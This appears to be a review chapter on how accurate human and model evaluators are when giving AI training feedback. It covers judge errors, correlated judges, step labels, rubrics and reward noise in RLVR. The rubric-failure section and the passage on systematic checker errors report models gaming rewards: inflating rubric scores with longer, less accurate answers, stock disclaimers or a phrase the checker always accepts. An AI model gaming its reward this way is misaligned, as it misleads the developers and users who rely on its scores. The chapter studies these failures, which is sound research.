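| Evaluators | Task | Result | Guessing | Distance from guessing to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher (2019) | Pick the best of four Reddit summaries | 38% agreement | 25% | 17% |
| Two researchers (2019) | Pick the best of four Reddit summaries | 61% agreement | 25% | 48% |
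| Evaluator and researcher, with closer supervision (2020) | Pick the better of two Reddit summaries, in minutes | 77% agreement | 50% | 54% |
| Skilled non-experts (2023) | Answer a GPQA question, in over 30 minutes with web access | 34% correct | 25% | 12% |
| Experts in the field (2023) | Answer a GPQA question | 65% correct | 25% | 53% |
| Two professionals (2025) | Pick the better of two pieces of work, in over an hour | 71% agreement | About 50% | 42% |

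The non-experts scored about what they would have if they had known 12 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. The extra time and web access did not make up for their lack of knowledge of the field. The effect of extra time on people who do know the field is less clear. The GDPval experts spent far longer on each comparison than the Reddit evaluators and agreed less, but they were comparing much more complicated work.

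### How model judges do on harder problems

Model judges are easier to study than people because researchers can show the same judge thousands of answers to problems with known solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times, along with about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of the answers from all 15. It received the problem and the proposed solution without an answer key, wrote out its reasoning and marked the solution correct or incorrect.

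The researchers rated a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and divided the problems into four equal groups. As problems got harder, judges rejected more of the right answers. Their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

Gupta and Joshi, whose survey draws on this study, report that a judge wrongly rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest. The judge appears to be OpenAI's GPT-4o, since Zhou and colleagues used its verdicts to investigate why judges reject correct answers.

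One study found that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging. If its own solution is wrong, it may reject a right answer for not matching. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution, which leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because it has a one-in-two chance of having picked the same wrong option. If it sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy is 25 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found judges below 50 per cent on the hardest reasoning questions, and they give this as the explanation.

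### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

How well a judge catches wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues tested judges on wrong answers that different models gave to the same set of mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger Alibaba model.

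Weaker models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or fail to give a final answer. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason correctly from that mistake, so each later step looks fine. A judge can only catch this kind of error by noticing the missing case.

The fall from 68 to 17 per cent may overstate the effect. The judge and the stronger model come from the same family, so they may share mistakes that a Llama model does not make. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, a strong model's right answer counts as a mistake, and so does the judge's decision to accept it. Zhou and colleagues used several extra checks to avoid rejecting right answers in an unusual form, but these would not catch a wrong key. Neither problem is likely to account for the whole result, because nearly all the judges showed the same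 pattern and it also appeared on the general knowledge and reasoning questions.

This makes a model judge least useful on strong models. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o discard the answers it judged wrong. On moderately easy mathematics problems, this helped weak and middling models most. The filtering narrowed Gemma2-9B's gap to the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The strongest models gained little, because GPT-4o caught few of their mistakes.

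### Whether better judges solve the problem

A natural response is to use a stronger judge. Across all the problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On problems of medium difficulty, the two abilities rose together almost in a straight line. On hard problems, however, a stronger judge helped much less. One group of mathematics problems was hard enough that the 15 models solved them only 20 to 30 per cent of the time on average. Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent of these and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, but both judged answers with about 70 per cent accuracy. (This figure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.)

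Zhou and colleagues suggest that even their best models were not good enough at these problems for the extra ability to help. If so, a much stronger judge could still do better. The exact percentages are already out of date, because the judges date from 2025 or earlier and the best models of 2026 would easily solve many of the same problems. The finding that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer may last longer, because newer judges also have to assess newer models.

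Zhou and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. These judges still rejected more right answers on harder problems and caught fewer of the mistakes made by stronger models. They also caught fewer mistakes as problems got harder, which the ordinary judges had not done consistently.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. This is odd if a question has only one right answer, because a model could judge by solving the question itself and comparing answers. Its judgments would then be right at least as often as its solutions, assuming the questions are equally difficult. A model that judges less accurately than this would do better to ignore the proposed working.

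A reference answer helps a judge but does not make it fully reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark for judges that can see a reference answer. General-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on its hard items, and the best systems lost 8.

Judges also differ in which mistakes they make. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one model judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges lean towards accepting answers, unlike simple answer checkers. But they describe a reward model that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Developers therefore have to measure both kinds of error for the judge they use.

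### Whether more judges help

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a developer could get a reliable verdict by taking a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer counted as correct was the most common one among 100 people.

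The judges were wrong between 28 and 36 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent of the pairs. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli converts the overlap in the judges' mistakes into a number of independent votes:

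n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always err on the same items (φ = 1). The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6 votes.

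All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs in total, including those where their wrong answers differed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 pairs, a judge saw a contradiction that most people did not see.

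"Wrong" here means that a model disagreed with most people. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided, and the models may have shared a reasonable interpretation of some of them, which would make the judges look less accurate than they are. It does not make them more independent, and Kohli found about the same number of effective votes (2.0) when models had to choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

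Kohli also argues that difficult items explain little of the overlap, accounting for only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's expected and actual accuracy. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss any items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

People's mistakes also overlap, but less. On the main set of questions, Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. Weighting the models' votes more cleverly recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes, even when the weighting methods could use the gold labels.

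### How accuracy falls, and why

Model judges' average accuracy seems to fall gradually as problems get harder. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the share of right answers that judges accepted fell steadily from the easiest problems to the hardest, but results varied more among the harder problems. A judge may do well on one hard problem and reject nearly every right answer to another that it cannot solve. The average can still fall smoothly because different problems become too hard at different points.

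None of these studies includes a comparable curve for people. The best evidence on what limits human judges is about expertise. On GPQA, experts scored 31 percentage points higher than skilled non-experts. None of the studies gave the same evaluators different amounts of time for the same task, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from rushing.

Missing information can also matter more than the difficulty of the task, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A judge can read the whole of a written solution, but a wrong solution with no obvious slips contains fewer signs of error. When Zhou and colleagues kept the judge and the problems the same and changed only the model that wrote the wrong answers, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell by 51 percentage points. That is about as large as the effect of difficulty on rejecting right answers.

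A judge's accuracy on one model's answers may therefore be a weak predictor of its accuracy on a stronger model's answers. Training creates the same problem because the model keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

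## Does more detailed feedback make up for a harder task?

Since evaluators make more mistakes on harder tasks, a developer may want to collect more information from each judgement. An evaluator could mark the line where a proof goes wrong, check the proof against a list of criteria or write a better one, rather than just approve or reject it. This detail helps when evaluators can judge the parts of an answer more reliably than the whole. It doesn't help with a flaw they would miss even when judging each part, and it takes time they could have spent on other answers.

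### The forms feedback can take

| Form | What the evaluator does | What one judgement can tell the model | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Decides whether the answer is good enough | At most 1 bit | Passing an answer because most of it looks right |
| Choose the better of two | Reads both answers and picks one | At most 1 bit | Rewarding the less bad of two wrong answers |
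| Score from 1 to 10 | Places the answer on a scale | At most 3.3 bits | One evaluator's 6 is another's 8 |
| Correction | Finds a fault and replaces it | Where the fault is, and one way to fix it | The replacement has faults of its own |
| Written critique | Finds a fault and explains it | Where the fault is, and why it is one | A convincing complaint about something correct |
| Label on each step | Checks every step up to the first mistake | At most 4.4 bits for 20 steps | More labels, so more chances to mislabel |
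| Scored rubric | Decides whether each criterion holds | At most 1 bit per criterion, before adding up | Ignoring whatever the criteria leave out |
| Full demonstration | Does the whole task | A complete answer to imitate | Teaching the demonstrator's mistakes and limits |

The figures in bits are upper limits, reached only when every possible result is equally likely. On hard tasks, a verdict usually carries much less information. If a model gets 19 out of 20 attempts wrong, another "wrong" is expected, so even a perfectly accurate verdict carries only 0.29 bits on average. Feedback that locates the mistake is still informative, because the mistake could be anywhere in the solution.

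Corrections and demonstrations contain the most detail, but the evaluator has to be able to do at least part of the task. People could recognise a good backflip by the hopping robot, but they could not have shown it which joint to move when. Writing a critique takes less skill. However, the usual training algorithms need a number, so a developer has to turn the critique into a score, use it to revise the answer, show it to another evaluator or train a model on the critique itself.

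### One verdict or twenty labels

Suppose a model writes a 20-step solution to a mathematics problem. A checker compares the final answer with an answer key and gives one verdict, while an evaluator labels each step right or wrong. Suppose each judgement has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent.

The verdict is right 95 per cent of the time, but "wrong" could refer to any of the 20 steps. The chance that all 20 step labels are right is

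0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so 64 per cent of labelled solutions contain at least one bad label, and the average is one. At 30 seconds a step, the labels also take ten minutes, whereas the checker takes a fraction of a second.

In return, the labels often show where the mistake is. If the first real mistake is at step 12 and the evaluator stops at the first step that looks wrong, they stop at the right step 54 per cent of the time. They stop too early, at a correct step, 43 per cent of the time, and miss the mistake the other 3 per cent.

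A solution with 19 correct labels and one wrong one is still useful for training, but much less useful for deciding whether the whole solution is correct. A developer who rejected every solution with a step marked wrong would reject 64 per cent of the completely correct ones. To reject only 5 per cent of them, the developer would need evaluators who mislabel only about one step in 390. Having three evaluators vote on each step would triple the work, but it would reduce the error rate per label to 0.7 per cent and leave 86 per cent of solutions with no wrong labels. That calculation assumes the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, but the mistakes of Kohli's nine model judges were correlated.

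The example favours verdicts over step labels in one way, because the evaluator has an answer key for the verdict. Without a key, an evaluator has to read the steps to reach a verdict, and can misjudge any of them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that deciding whether a solution is correct in this case amounts to looking for its first mistake. Recording where the mistake is then takes almost no extra work. Step labels therefore add substantial work mainly on tasks where answers are already easy to check.

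### Step-by-step supervision in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have led them to favour one method.

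The researchers mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because each had to contain at least one step that the model had scored wrongly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

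A reward model trained on the labels estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. It then picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 per cent of its picks had the right final answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it picked a right answer for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

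This comparison was not clean, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the one trained on final answers had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-trained model supplied them. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on whole-solution verdicts at every training set size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large model also worked better than verdicts based on the answer key, which count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

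Lightman and colleagues think step labels did well because the reward model doesn't have to work out where a solution went wrong. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains a mistake. They note that Uesato and colleagues (2022) found similar results from step labels and final answers on grade-school mathematics. The difference between the two studies' results fits the idea that detailed feedback helps more on harder problems, but Lightman and colleagues also used many more labels, and they attribute the difference to that.

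The reward model was used only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can learn which bad steps score well.

In an early phase, the project also let labellers write their own next step when all the suggested ones were wrong. The solutions often went through many reasonable steps with little progress, or needed constant correction. The researchers dropped this procedure, and its labels make up about 5 per cent of the data.

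To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' gold labels at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept testing people afterwards and removed those whose work got worse. If the 75 per cent refers to whole solutions of 20 steps, someone who barely passed was mislabelling about 1.4 per cent of steps. If it refers to single steps, they were mislabelling 25 per cent and would have labelled almost no 20-step solutions without a mistake.

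### What later reasoning models used instead

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how answer keys and tests replaced reward models in mathematics and programming. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives at most one bit of feedback per attempt, but a checker can score a huge number of attempts for the cost of having a person read one carefully. If a bad step appears in many failed attempts and few successful ones, training makes it less likely even though nobody has marked it as wrong. A large number of automatic verdicts can therefore partly substitute for detailed labels.

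Answer keys aren't enough on their own, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds criteria to penalise spurious reasoning steps, even when the final answer is correct.

Researchers have also tried to label steps without people. A program takes a solution up to a certain step and has a model finish it several times. If enough of the attempts reach the right answer, the program labels the step as correct. *SCAN* (2025) explains that these labels are often wrong because the model that finishes the solutions makes mistakes.

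The program rejects more correct steps as problems get harder. Suppose it makes eight attempts to finish the problem from each step and accepts the step if any attempt succeeds. If the model can finish from a correct step 30 per cent of the time, all eight attempts fail, and the program rejects the step, in about 6 per cent of cases. On a harder problem that the model can finish only 5 per cent of the time, the program rejects about 66 per cent of correct steps.

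The opposite error is giving credit to a bad step because the model later notices the mistake and recovers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a correction for this. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps with only a few successful endings are unreliable and behave in training like wrong steps labelled as correct. On a hard problem, though, a correct step may also have only a few successful endings, so success rates alone can't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

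### Clear rules and higher pay

Most tasks don't have an answer key, so developers have to tell evaluators what to look for. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested how much the instructions matter compared with pay. In the study, 307 people judged whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got clear rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another got a vaguer version of the rules. A third group was told only that a wheelchair user had to be able to get in without help. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of their £4.50.

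People with clear rules were right 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for the vaguer rules and 74.9 per cent for the general standard. The bonus made much less difference (80.1 per cent with it and 78.2 per cent without). It also added 27 per cent to the time per photograph, while clear rules added 15 per cent compared with the general standard.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of rules, because one of the researchers had used those same rules to decide the right answers. Someone who had never heard of the handrail rule could reasonably think that a wheelchair user would manage a ramp without a handrail, and lose a point for it. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling people how the researchers would mark them. That still helps a developer who knows what they want, but it is less useful to one who is unsure what a good answer looks like. Each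 photograph also took only about three seconds to judge, so the result may not apply to work that takes an expert an hour.

### Rubrics for medical answers

A rubric applies the same idea to longer answers. HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and a model judge checks which criteria an answer meets.

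To find out whether the judge could be trusted, the HealthBench researchers also had physicians apply 34 shared criteria to a large sample of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians. Each case was usually judged by two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Because 77 per cent of all decisions were "yes", two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35 per cent of the time. Breaking a judgement into small questions still left plenty of room for differences of opinion.

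Which physician was judging explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in decisions, so disagreement did not come mainly from some physicians being stricter than others. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8 per cent, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question was unsettled. A developer can address missing context, although it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

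Physicians can also disagree about what belongs in the rubric. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics by how they ranked the same AI-written clinical notes. Across seven experiments, the typical rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.57. If there are no ties, two such rubrics put a pair of notes in the same order 69 to 78 per cent of the time. Compared with how well clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, model-written rubrics agreed with them less well at first and slightly better in the last three experiments.

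### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, turned rubrics into a training reward. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the other version, a model judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did better overall.

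In one experiment, the same small model was trained with different kinds of feedback on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Feedback used for training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
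| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating full expert answers came last, although those answers were the most detailed feedback. A rubric and a reference answer each raised the score by about 8 percentage points compared with a plain mark, and using both raised it by 12. All the rubric results in the table come from the version with a single mark, so the training algorithm never received the separate criteria. The detail must have helped by making the judge more accurate.

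Training on rubrics improved results over plain marks by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, but HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which gives models trained on them an advantage. On GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions give no such advantage, the relative improvement was at most 7 per cent.

### Where rubrics fail

A year later, a Scale AI team that included three of the same researchers looked for cases where rubric scores rose without the answers getting better (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three of the best models then checked the judges' decisions.

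Before training, the weak judge disagreed with this panel on 17 per cent of medical criteria and the strong judge on 8 per cent. If those errors were independent, the weak judge would grade a ten-criterion rubric without a mistake 15 per cent of the time, and the strong judge 44 per cent.

The weak judge's mistakes mattered more as training went on. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. In the medical run with the weak judge, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early on and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

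Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, for things an answer implied but never stated, or for something on roughly the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a direct test for this in which researchers delete the passage that earned the credit, and judges sometimes still award it.

People may have similar trouble judging what an answer leaves unsaid. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers. Their sharpest disagreements often involved plausible answers that only implied details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans.

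A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. The three panel models compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

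Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. Only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion about seeing a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer.

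This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more weight on errors. The panel was made up of models, and a patient or physician might have marked the answers down less for their extra length. Still, the panel also rated the answers lower for factual correctness, which is less a matter of taste.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines another problem with adding up criteria, which is that an answer that misses a critical criterion can win the points back on easier ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an answer that fails to send someone with chest pain to hospital loses 1.0, but can make up the loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random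 criteria during training, so that the model can't rely on a fixed list.

### Outputs too long to judge whole

Step labels and rubrics still require someone to read the whole answer. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider what a developer can do when the answer is too long for an evaluator to judge as a whole. Suppose an essay makes ten arguments of 200 words each, and an evaluator can't reliably judge more than 200 words at a time. The evaluator can still score a single argument or a ten-point outline. Yan and Lipton divide the model the same way, so that one part decides which argument comes next and another writes it.

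They prove that numerical scores for the separate arguments can be enough to train both parts. Over K essays, the total shortfall from the best essays possible under this scheme grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per essay shrinks roughly as 1/√K. A hundred times as many essays cut that average to about a tenth. Mistakes in separate arguments add up rather than multiply. This requires each argument's score to include a large bonus for ending at the point set in the outline. Otherwise, the model could write an elegant passage that leaves the next argument with nothing to build on.

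Comparisons between short passages can show which version of each argument is better, but not which arguments belong in the essay, so evaluators may also have to compare outlines. They could imagine each point written as well as possible, which is easier but favours ambitious outlines that the model can't yet carry out. Or they could allow for how well the model currently writes, which is more accurate but requires keeping track of its progress. In Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the error that comes from the passages takes 16 times as many passage comparisons with the first method and 4 times as many with the second.

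These results are proofs about a simplified model and include no experiment on real essays. They assume that people already know a good way to divide the work, and that the value of the whole is the sum of its parts' scores. A novel may not fit the second assumption, since two chapters that are good on their own can contradict each other. The proofs also assume that people judge short pieces accurately, but a physicist in 1880 could have approved every paragraph of a paper on the aether, because most physicists then believed it existed.

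## How much error in the reward can training survive?

Detailed feedback still contains mistakes, so a developer also needs to know how many mistakes training can tolerate. The pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics and short programs, where researchers with a trustworthy checker can deliberately add errors to the reward and measure what the model learned.

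### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a checker gives an answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. It accepts wrong answers with probability a (the false positive rate) and rejects right answers with probability b (the false negative rate). On average, a right answer earns 1 − b and a wrong answer earns a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong answers get 0.2, so J = 0.7. This is smaller than the J = 1 of a perfect checker, but right answers still get more reward on average. A checker that decides by coin toss has J = 0.

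*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis of J by Rad and colleagues. If the errors are random and J is above zero, a model can in principle still learn the task perfectly. Training collapses if J is below zero.

Now suppose the same checker also has a systematic error, and always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. Those answers earn 1.0 while right answers earn 0.9, so once a model discovers the phrase, training favours using it over solving the problem.

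Measuring J before training would barely reveal this danger. If 1 per cent of wrong answers contain the phrase at that point, the false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.208 and J falls from 0.7 to 0.692.

### How group-relative training uses the reward

Many developers run RLVR with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

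Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's "advantage". Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the checker accepts 4 of 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. A wrong attempt that the checker accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one. If the checker accepts or rejects all 16 attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

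Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out what happens when an error flips every reward in a group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the average m becomes 1 − m, and the distance from the average changes sign:

(1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m) = −(rᵢ − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage keeps its size and points the wrong way. If this happens to a group with probability p, the expected advantage is

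(1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

When p = 0.2, the expected signal still points towards right answers at 60 per cent of its full size, and when p = 0.5 it is zero.

Plesner and colleagues also analyse a version with two independent errors. With probability a, the checker accepts all the wrong attempts in a group, and with probability b, it rejects all the right ones. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, neither error occurs in 72 per cent of groups. Both occur in 2 per cent, which reverses the rewards. In the other 26 per cent, every attempt gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. The expected signal is therefore 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 of its full size, which again equals J.

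These formulas apply only when an error affects the whole group at once and errors are drawn independently each time the problem comes up. Errors that affect attempts individually partly reorder the ranking within the group instead of reversing it, and dividing by the standard deviation then breaks the simple scaling. GRPO also "clips" how much the model can gain from moving far in one update, and beyond that limit the (1 − 2p) result no longer holds exactly. The optimiser rescales the updates too, so cutting the signal to 60 per cent doesn't necessarily cut the learning speed to 60 per cent. The derivation shows how training can still work despite many errors, but it can't be used to predict how much performance a developer will lose.

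### Three experiments that seem to disagree

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, a fairly small Alibaba model. They trained it on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP set, each with three tests, then scored its programs on 90 other exercises using the correct test results. The table gives the average score at two late points in training, over four runs per row (six for the 10 per cent row). Before training, the model scored 0.487.

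| Chance of flipping a group | Expected signal | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied too much for a useful interval) |

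Losing 40 per cent of the expected signal lowered performance by less than one point on average. This fits Rad and colleagues' prediction that random errors mainly slow learning. But the intervals include losses of almost three points, and they reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 exercises.

Whole-group flips may also harm training less than other kinds of error. At a 10 per cent error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 when the researchers flipped attempts separately, and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results. The last two averages come from only two runs each.

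Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced answers in the key with wrong ones that the same model had produced. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent lower than with clean training when a tenth of the key was wrong and 9.8 per cent lower when all of it was wrong, and they found no safe level of error in between.

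Some earlier research had suggested that models learn almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one of those datasets and found that 8 were right answers that the original key or the checker had missed. After checking the whole dataset, they removed 16.4 per cent of it. A model trained with a key that really was all wrong did about as well as one rewarded merely for putting an answer in a box.

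Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made by accident. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that are meant to answer them. They checked 600 of the pairs by hand and corrected 372 (62 per cent). Five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the uncorrected pairs than when trained on the corrected ones.

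Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance for error, but only in some models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and replaced some of the correct answers in each answer key with the wrong answers the model gave most often. With up to 30 per cent of the key wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from training with a correct key. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent of the key wrong. The Llama models got worse results on those subjects once half the key was wrong, as did the Qwen models on graph puzzles.

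The Llama model's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however much of the answer key was wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. Rahman and colleagues then gave a Llama base model further training on mathematical text, followed by worked examples with full reasoning. The model could then learn from a key that was 70 per cent wrong. The amount of error that training can survive therefore depends partly on what the model already knows.

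### How far the results fit together

If a group is flipped by chance, the next visit to the same problem will probably undo the effect, but a wrong key repeats its error every time. The right answer always earns 0 and one particular wrong answer always earns 1, so the gap between them is always −1. In both mathematics studies, the model already tended to give that wrong answer. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149 per cent more reward on average from the wrong key than from the correct one, because it could easily repeat its old mistakes. Only what the model learns from correctly marked problems can outweigh the effect of a wrong key.

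The studies also differ in what they count as a loss. Zhu and Kang treat a drop of 1.5 per cent as evidence against a safe level of error. That drop would fall within Plesner and colleagues' margin of error, so the two results may not conflict at low error rates.

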